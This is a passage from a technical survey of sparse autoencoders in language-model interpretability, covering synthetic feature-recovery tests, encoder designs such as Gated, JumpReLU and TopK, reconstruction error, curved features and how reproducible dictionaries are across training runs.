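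Too high an L0 can also do more damage than these tests suggest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues on synthetic data with 128 features, where the number of active features varied between inputs. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50, counting a feature as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.9.

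### Uneven frequencies and scales

Some features of text, such as the presence of a noun, are common, while others appear once in millions of tokens. O'Neill and colleagues repeated their experiments with a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are frequent and strong and the rest become steadily rarer and weaker. When the true codes were available, the MLP's MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was available, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding still did best but by a smaller margin. Rare, weak features contribute little to the reconstruction error, so training without labels does little to make an autoencoder find them.

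Chen and colleagues developed a method that adjusts groups of latents towards chosen activation frequencies. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it recovered every feature when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9% of them when they did not.

A common check on real models is to train two autoencoders and trust the latents that both learn. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) tested this check on synthetic data whose features occurred at uneven frequencies. The data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time and some tending to occur together. Latents that more closely matched one in the other autoencoder also tended to be closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625 between the two similarities. But about 5 to 15 latents per autoencoder, depending on the random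 starting weights, had a close match in the other and resembled no true feature. These latents were rarely active, so agreement between runs is useful evidence that a latent is real but can be misleading for rarely active ones.

Recovery also depends on how strongly the activations vary in each direction. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated data from 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with two active at a time, and stretched some dimensions up to 100 times more than others. The stretching is reversible, so it loses no information. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.84 for autoencoders trained on the original data but 0.50 for those trained on the stretched data, which is close to the score for unrelated directions. Stretching a dimension by a factor of 100 multiplies its squared error by 10,000, so training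 mostly ignores errors in the unstretched dimensions. The original scale was best only because the features were sparse on that scale, and nobody knows which scale this is for a language model.

### From artificial activations to language models

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) combines several of these complications in one generator: correlated features, uneven frequencies, superposition and a hierarchy in which some features require others. Its standard data set has 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses this data to check the scores that researchers apply to real models, by training many autoencoders on the artificial activations and testing whether those with higher scores are also closer to the true features.

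Even this generator adds up fixed directions, so its data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Recovering its features shows that an autoencoder works if activations have this form, but is not evidence that a language model's activations do. If the model represents some properties as curves or as interacting groups of directions, there may be no single direction to recover for each of them.

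Researchers cannot assume that recovery rates on synthetic data will hold for language models. The rates range from nearly 100% in some synthetic experiments to the 7 to 9% that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in another. They depend on the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations, all of which are unknown for a language model. Failures in simple settings are more informative, because they reveal mechanisms such as hedging that researchers can then look for in real activations.

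Artificial activations also do not come from a model, so no later layer takes them as input. These experiments therefore cannot test whether a network uses the directions that an autoencoder finds.

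## What the weights of trained encoders and decoders show

Researchers can inspect a trained sparse autoencoder's encoder vectors and dictionary directions even when they don't know the true features. Comparing the two sets shows how the autoencoder handles overlapping directions. Multiplying these vectors by the host model's weights shows which tokens a latent responds to and which outputs it promotes.

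### Detecting a direction and adding it back

A dictionary direction should match what its latent contributes to the activation. An encoder vector should have a large dot product with activations that contain this direction and a small one with activations that don't, even if they contain similar directions. The same vector could serve both purposes if all the directions in a dictionary were perpendicular, but the purposes conflict when directions overlap.

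An example dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and all biases are zero. With tied weights, each encoder vector equals its dictionary direction, so the activation (0.6, 0.8) gives the first latent a value of 0.6 even though the first direction is absent. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) avoids this error because its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while its dot product with (1, 0) is still 1. Similarly, the encoder vector (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 1 with the second direction and 0 with the first.

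If both directions are present with strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Tied weights give both latents a value of 1.6, which is 60% too high, while the adjusted encoder vectors give the correct values of 1 and 1. A TopK encoder with tied weights would make the same error, because both latents should be active and only their values are wrong. A bias of −0.6 would stop the tied first latent from responding to one unit of the second direction, but not to two. It would also subtract 0.6 from the latent's value when its own direction is present.

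The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so its cosine similarity with its own dictionary direction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, if two directions have cosine similarity c, an encoder vector that cancels the overlap has cosine similarity √(1 − c²) with its own direction and length 1/√(1 − c²). For c = 0.9, the similarity is 0.44 and the length is 2.3. A longer encoder vector also amplifies noise, so cancelling the overlap fully is not always best for very similar directions.

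When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, an encoder can't cancel every overlap. Suppose the dictionary also contains (0, 1). Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so the first latent's encoder vector must overlap with at least one of them. ReLU helps when (0, 1) is present alone, because its dot product with (1, −0.75) is −0.75, which ReLU turns into zero. But if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both present with strength 1, the first latent's value is 0.25 instead of 1.

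We can also calculate how much overlap has to remain. Suppose each of m latents has a dot product of 1 with its own direction. The matrix of dot products between all encoder vectors and all directions then has a trace of m and a rank of at most d, so the squares of its entries must sum to at least m²/d. The average squared dot product with another latent's direction is therefore at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

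For 16,384 latents in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, this corresponds to a typical dot product of about 0.015. Random directions with tied weights would give about 0.017, so separate encoder vectors can't reduce the average overlap much. They can, however, reduce the large overlaps between close neighbours in exchange for slightly larger overlaps elsewhere.

### Tied and untied weights

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights to save memory and because they expected each latent's two vectors to be similar. They also wanted to avoid having to choose which of the two to interpret, since tying leaves only one vector per latent.

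Bricken and colleagues did not tie the encoder vectors to the dictionary directions, and found that the two diverged during training. Three of their latents respond to different kinds of base64 strings, which encode binary data as text. These latents have similar dictionary directions. Their encoder vectors are also similar but point further apart, which helps to distinguish the three kinds of string, as one would expect from the two-dimensional calculation. However, Bricken and colleagues describe this pattern only qualitatively, and they caution that the evidence for their design choices is anecdotal rather than from rigorous ablations.

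Tied weights are still in use. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) compute each latent from the dot product of the activation with the latent's own dictionary direction, so they need no separate encoder matrix. They learn only a few extra numbers per latent for scales and thresholds. Their main baseline also had tied weights, so their results don't show how much tying worsens performance. The effect may depend on where the activations come from, since Cunningham and colleagues saw a drop only on MLP activations.

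### How similar the two vectors are

Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder vector and its decoder vector. He concluded that the two should not be tied, because the encoder, unlike the decoder, has to minimise interference from similar features.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the same quantity in two public collections of sparse autoencoders. For Gemma-2-9B, the average similarity was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was substantially lower at every depth. These values indicate a strong relationship, because two random vectors in 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. But the angles between the vectors are still wide, about 37° for a similarity of 0.8 and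 60° for 0.5.

If overlap between directions were the only reason a latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ, their cosine similarity would measure how much the decoder vector overlaps with its neighbours. Suppose the encoder vector is the part of the decoder vector that no weighted sum of its neighbours can reproduce. If the neighbours can reproduce a share s of the decoder vector's squared length, the cosine similarity is √(1 − s). A similarity of 0.8 would then correspond to a share of 36%, and a similarity of 0.55 to 70%.

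The difference between the two models fits this account, since the Llama dictionaries have eight latents per dimension and the Gemma dictionaries fewer than five. But the models and training procedures also differ. Crowding is also not the only possible cause, because a good detector tilts away from any direction in which activations vary a lot, whether or not the dictionary contains that direction. A better test would check whether, within one dictionary, latents with closer neighbours have lower similarities.

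Nanda also found a case in which the encoder and decoder vectors were almost unrelated. More than half of his latents were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder vectors but different decoder vectors, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Judged by the decoder alone, they would have looked like thousands of distinct latents.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar group of very rare latents, almost none of which were interpretable. They could separate this group from the others by combining how often each latent was active, its bias, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. They regard the group as an artifact of training. Nanda suspected that the shared encoder vector reflects something real in the model, because it reappeared when he trained with different random seeds, but he could not interpret it.

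### Which tokens a latent detects and which it promotes

A description based on the text that activates a latent captures what the encoder detects, which can differ from the latent's effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that is active only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly made the token "s" less likely to come next, as in "let's". This autoencoder had tied weights, so the difference came entirely from the host model, which uses the same direction to recognise the apostrophe and to predict the "s".

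Liu and Deng looked for both roles in the weights alone. They took the dot product of each encoder vector with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A high dot product means the token tends to activate the latent. They also multiplied each dictionary direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The resulting logits show which tokens the latent promotes. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

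Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They set the cutoffs at the medians of one layer and applied them to all the others. In the Gemma models, about a quarter of latents passed the test on the output side. The share was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. The input side gave nearly the same curve. This is expected because Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and its encoder vectors are similar to its dictionary directions.

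The two curves differ in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices. In the early layers, many latents matched coherent groups of input tokens, but almost none matched output tokens. The share that matched input tokens was negligible after the first third of the model, while the share that matched output tokens rose to over 50% in the last layer. A researcher who checked only the dictionary directions would therefore find little in the early layers, even though many latents there detect specific tokens.

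The shape of these curves is more reliable than the percentages. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the average share for Gemma-2-9B's output side from 50% to 10%, but left the ranking of layers almost unchanged. Liu and Deng also used a language model to judge whether the top tokens had a coherent meaning, and the results largely matched their classification. However, they gave the model only token lists, and their sample excluded latents that met only some of the criteria.

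To test whether the output scores predict real effects, Liu and Deng set single latents to zero and subtracted only their contribution from the activation, leaving the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a non-semantic latent with a direction of similar length, at the same position in the text, changed that logit by 0.13 at most. This comparison is biased towards semantic latents, because the other latent had no particular connection to the token. But removing semantic latents also had a much larger effect on the whole distribution of next tokens, a measure that isn't biased in the same way. The experiment tests only the decoder's side, because setting a latent to zero can't show whether the predicted inputs activate it.

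Most latents failed the token test, but some of them may affect how the model moves information between positions. Each attention head in a transformer computes a query for the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier one. Liu and Deng passed the dictionary directions through the next layer's query and key matrices and calculated how much attention each latent would give to every other. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives a total of more than 95% of its attention to ten other latents. They found that 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B were query specialists.

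Removing a query specialist from a real text changed attention in the relevant head far more than removing a comparable latent did. The median ratio was at least 43 in every layer the researchers tested. The 54% and 10% are harder to interpret, because each latent in the calculation competes with the entire dictionary, while only a small fraction of latents are active in a real text. The Llama dictionary is also twice as large, which makes it harder for ten latents to receive 95% of the attention.

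### Good detectors can be poor controls

The difference between input and output roles matters for steering, which means adding a latent's dictionary direction to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. A natural choice is a latent that is active on text about the desired topic. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) tests this approach with two scores, both based on the tokens that the latent's dictionary direction promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent is active. The output score measures how well they match the change in the model's output when the latent is amplified.

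Latents with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the topic. The study covers only the residual stream of Gemma 2 models and tests steering with one latent at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of steering with several at once.

Combining several latents does not remove the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranks latents by statistical importance scores and steers with the top k. Success did not rise consistently with k, because some highly ranked latents had little or negative effect. Replacing the lower half of the selection with random latents of similar rank sometimes improved the result. This is weaker evidence than the inconsistent effect of increasing k, because some random sets would do better by chance.

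Despite these findings, a latent with a high input score may still detect a topic correctly. In an early layer, for example, it may supply that information to later layers without directly promoting any word. Such a latent would be useful for monitoring the model but not for steering it.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

Apart from choosing which latents are active, an encoder has to estimate their values, and the L1 penalty biases these estimates. Consider a single latent whose direction has length one and is present in the activation with strength x. If the latent's value is z, the loss is

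(x − z)² + λz.

The derivative with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = x − λ/2.

If x is below λ/2, the best value is zero. The penalty subtracts λ/2 from every active latent, whatever its strength. With λ = 0.2, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, this reduces a strength of 2 by 5% and a strength of 0.2 by half. A larger λ gives sparser codes but more shrinkage.

Training also keeps the decoder from compensating with longer directions, so the whole reconstruction is too short. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this bias and confirmed that it grew with λ.

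Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct shrinkage in an autoencoder already trained on a one-layer model. They froze its encoder and decoder directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage, but gave only a small part of the improvement they achieved with a new encoder. The L1 penalty therefore seems to do harm mainly by leading training to worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

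### Separating selection from magnitude

The penalty is useful for deciding which latents should be active but harmful for estimating their values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated encoder separates the two operations:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for latents that should be active and 0 for the rest. The second factor estimates the values, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. To save parameters, each latent uses the same encoder vector in both factors, apart from a learned scale, so the design adds only two numbers per latent.

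The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, which gives gradient-based training no signal, so the penalty is computed on the positive part of the sum inside the brackets. A third loss term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation from these sums, because the L1 penalty alone would push them all below zero. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't affect the dictionary directions. Performance fell when the researchers unfroze it.

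"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated and ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. Each training step of a Gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation, so the paper gives the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated autoencoders still preserved more of the host model's predictive accuracy at the same L0, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same accuracy. Total training time usually increases by much less than 50%, because much of it is spent running the host model and loading activations.

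Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters who did not know which autoencoder each latent came from scored its interpretability from 0 to 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. All the raters were the paper's authors or their colleagues.

Because both factors use the same encoder vectors, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a linear map followed by JumpReLU, a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU encoder with a negative bias also sets small values to zero, but it lowers the rest. For example, if three latents have dot products of 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0, a ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.7 returns 0, 0.2 and 1.3, while a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.7 returns 0, 0.9 and 2.0.

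A JumpReLU autoencoder learns these thresholds directly and can penalise the number of active latents instead of their total size. A slight change in a threshold usually does not change which latents are active, so training has to estimate the gradient from values close to the threshold. Xiao and Wilson credit the combination of JumpReLU and its training objective with better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

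TopK encoders avoid the penalty, but they often need extra measures to prevent dead latents, because a latent that never ranks among the top k receives no training signal. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings (single vectors that summarise a text) of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. They added a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed, and no latents were dead at the end of training. However, these dictionaries were small, with at most about 9,200 latents in the main experiments.

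The other drawback of TopK is that it gives every input the same number of latents. BatchTopK lets the number vary. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two activations, one with latent values 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.4, and the other with 1.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps two values from each, including the 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which gives three latents to the first activation and one to the second. The code for an activation then depends on the other activations in the batch. To avoid this after training, researchers replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, which turns the encoder into a JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for every latent.

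| Encoder | When a latent is active | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Its dot product plus bias is above zero | Values are too small |
| Gated | Its gate is above zero | Up to 50% more computation per training step |
| JumpReLU | Its value is above its own threshold | Training has to approximate the gradient |
| TopK | Its value is among the k largest for the input | Same number of latents for every input |
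| BatchTopK | Its value is among the largest in the batch | Codes depend on the batch during training |

All five produce only non-negative values, so they need two latents for features that point in opposite directions, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Wieciech and colleagues let one latent take positive or negative values. Like JumpReLU, their encoder uses thresholds to select latents and doesn't subtract the thresholds from the values. On activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, they compared their autoencoder with a Gated one that had twice as many latents. With 64 latents active on average, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, and the smaller one had a much lower share of dead latents.

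But raters who examined the positive and negative sides of these latents rarely found opposites they could name. The efficiency therefore doesn't show that the model's features come in opposite pairs. Many of the latents may combine two unrelated properties, which would make the dictionary smaller but harder to interpret.

### How strong an encoder should be

All of these encoders keep the same basic computation of one dot product per latent. Bricken and colleagues see this as a safeguard against finding features that the host model can't access. A ReLU latent does the same computation as a neuron in the model's MLP, so a single neuron in the next layer could detect anything that the latent detects.

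O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, whose MLP encoder gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2, think this limit is too strict. The later layers can indeed combine several neurons over several steps to detect something that no single neuron could.

Limiting the encoder to what a single neuron can compute guarantees that the host model could detect what a latent detects, but not that it does. Even a random encoder vector meets this limit, since a neuron could have that vector as its weights. TopK encoders exceed it, because whether a latent is active depends on the values of all the others. Removing a latent's contribution and measuring the effect on the output is a more direct test of whether the host model uses the latent.

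Another argument for simple encoders is practical. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that iterative methods are less suited to tracing computations through a model's weights because they have no explicit encoder. Liu and Deng's analysis of input tokens compares each latent's encoder vector with the token embeddings. This isn't possible with an MLP encoder or an iterative method, because no single vector determines when a latent is active. Researchers could still use the dictionary directions to see which tokens a latent promotes, but they would have to run text through the model to find out what activates it.

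## How completely and how repeatably activations are decomposed

Researchers can measure how much of each real activation a sparse autoencoder reconstructs, and whether a second training run gives the same dictionary.

### Measuring what is missing

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

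Here x̄ is the mean activation. FVU is 1 for a network that always returns x̄ and 0 for a perfect reconstruction. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

This number means little without L0, the average number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary of unlimited size could store every activation as its own direction. It would reconstruct each activation with one active latent but reveal no structure.

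L0 can also exaggerate how many features are present, because it counts tiny values as fully active. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that L0 overcounted features in synthetic data. Dividing the sum of a code's entries by its largest entry came closer to the true number, at least up to about 20 active features. For example, the code (2, 0.1, 0.1) has an L0 of 3 but scores 1.1 on this measure. On a related measure that also penalises reconstruction error, the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and other small models were much sparser than Gaussian noise. This supports the idea that language models have sparse structure, although Gaussian noise is a weak baseline.

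Researchers also replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the host model predicts the next token. Many papers report this as the share of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero and 100% is the original loss. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

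### Larger dictionaries and denser codes

That autoencoder had 16 million latents, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens. They also trained many smaller TopK autoencoders to see how the error depends on scale. For the best autoencoder at each compute budget, the results fit

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where C is the training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18% of the error above the floor of 0.09. If the formula held indefinitely, 9% of the variance would remain unexplained however large the autoencoder became. The floor is an extrapolation, but including one improved the fit substantially. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, that a sparse dictionary handles badly.

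In a separate fit, the error floor also depended on sparsity, and quadrupling the number of active latents lowered it by about 11%. Larger host models needed more latents to reach the same error.

Outside researchers can now make such measurements on public collections of trained autoencoders, including Gemma Scope 2 from Google DeepMind and Qwen-Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a collection for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-1.7B, it includes JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each trained at target L0s of 80 and 160. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The additional active latents therefore seem to supply parts of the activation that are small but matter to later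 layers.

On the outputs of attention layers, a dictionary with 65,000 latents recovered the model's predictions less reliably than one with 16,000 at the same L0. He et al. suspect that the larger dictionary broke stable features into less consistent pieces.

### Structure in the error

A sparse autoencoder's error, the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, is not just noise, because it can be partly predicted from x. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations to train linear maps that predict the error vector and its squared length from x. The maps explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length.

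Missing features would make part of the error linearly predictable from the activation. If the dictionary lacks a direction perpendicular to all the directions it has, the error contains the activation's whole component along the missing direction, and this component is a linear function of the activation. A larger dictionary should be able to learn such directions, and the linearly predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew.

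The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, remained a roughly constant share of the variance in the middle layers at a fixed L0, even as the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude. Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on this part, and it reconstructed its input less well and gave less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear part. Even so, the nonlinear part, like the linear part, increased the host model's prediction loss in proportion to its size.

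The encoder's amortisation gap explains little of the nonlinear error, because optimising the latents separately for each activation, instead of using the encoder, reduced that error only slightly. The limit on the number of active latents (L0) explains more, because the nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that some activations are intrinsically hard to write as a sum of a few latent directions.

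### Latents that are active on many tokens

Most latents in a trained autoencoder are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some are active on a large share. These dense latents could result from a flaw in training, or they could represent content that is present almost everywhere, in which case a sparse code is unsuited to representing it.

Deng, Jin and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They gave the autoencoder a parallel path that compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, without any sparsity constraint. The sparse dictionary then reconstructs only what this path misses. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, adding this path removed up to 84% of the dense latents. At the same L0, single concepts also became easier to read from a few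 latents.

The dense path mainly captured the leading PCA directions and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing what it carried multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 PCA directions, which are geometrically almost the same, multiplied it by only 2.8, and removing the 787 sparse latents most aligned with the dense part multiplied it by 2.9. Some of the damage probably occurs because removing such a large component gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. But the component's size alone does not seem to explain the damage, since removing the PCA directions did much less.

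The dense part also contained information that people would want to name. Removing it lowered the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related sparse latents made almost no difference. The dense path therefore makes the sparse dictionary cleaner but moves some of this information out of it. Like the PCA subspace in the earlier section, the 24-dimensional dense part has no preferred axes, so its individual numbers have no fixed meaning.

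### Circles and other curves

A language model may also represent a property as a position along a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular arrangements of days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

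A linear decoder needs more than one direction to reconstruct a circle. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct it exactly if two can be active at once. With more directions, the reconstruction stays exact and the code becomes slightly sparser, as measured by the L1 penalty. If each point on a circle of radius one is written as a weighted sum of the two nearest of m evenly spaced unit directions, the code entries add up to tan(π/m) / (π/m) on average, which is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen.

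In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), ReLU autoencoders trained on points from a circle covered the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. This reduced the loss by a small amount. A large dictionary trained on a real model's activations could similarly use many latents to represent a property that needs only a few.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, the same few latents are active along the whole curve, and their values give the position. In tiling, each latent covers one region of the curve. Five types of autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B did neither cleanly. They spread each curve over many overlapping latents, more than the number of dimensions the curve spans. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last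 digit and others to the decade.

To see such a curve, a researcher has to find the group of latents that represents it. Grouping latents by how similar their dictionary directions are works poorly, because latents for neighbouring parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping them by whether they tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked better.

These curves may be less continuous than they look. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between neighbouring weekdays on a circle through all seven have intermediate meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between.

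In Llama, positions between weekdays on the circle did not seem to represent time of day, although one might expect late Monday to lie closer to Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations for weekdays in almost 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text also stayed close to the seven weekday points.

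A dictionary with one latent per day may be a fair description of weekdays, although it does not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. This may not hold for properties such as temperature, which have no fixed set of values. It also depends on the layer, because moving an activation from a late layer around the circle of weekdays changed the output more smoothly than moving one from an earlier layer.

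### The same data with a different seed

A number called the seed determines a sparse autoencoder's random starting weights. If the host model's activations had a single correct decomposition and training reliably found it, the result would be the same for every seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximise total similarity, as is done for the MCC, once by encoder vector and once by dictionary direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

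Latents found in both runs were easier to describe on average, but many found in only one run also had clear meanings. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

With more runs, one can estimate how often each latent recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent's dictionary direction had a match in about 75% of the other runs. That share is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test is easier because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are smaller.

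The average hides a split. About half of the latents came back in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable and unstable latents, and compared their shares across encoders:

| Encoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
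| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

ReLU autoencoders were the most repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but they reconstructed less of the activation. The autoencoders in the second and third rows explain nearly the same variance, yet the ReLU one has far fewer unstable latents, although it needs almost three times as many active ones. ReLU autoencoders are therefore not more repeatable just because they leave out the difficult parts of the activation.

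Latents that recur across training runs can still be wrong. In Chanin and colleagues' synthetic example of hedging, a latent that mixed two features gave the lowest possible loss, so every successful run should learn the same wrong direction.

The unstable latents mattered less to the host model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To correct for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and next-token predictions. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

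Although the individual directions of the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they occupied much the same subspace. A synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. In the test, 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct points in a plane about equally well, and the random seed determines which set training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

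More training reduced the problem without removing it. The share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Different amounts of data

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when more training data would still change much of its dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 25 million tokens already preserved the host model's predictions almost as well as the reference. But only 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

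The 29% is less concerning given that Paulo and Belrose found two runs on identical data shared only 30% to 42% of their latents, though they studied other models. Still, the low figure at 5 million tokens shows that a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence that individual latents will reappear.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries converge as the amount of data grows, if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it. At least one of these conditions seems to fail in practice, because different seeds give different dictionaries even after billions of tokens.

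### Different dictionary sizes

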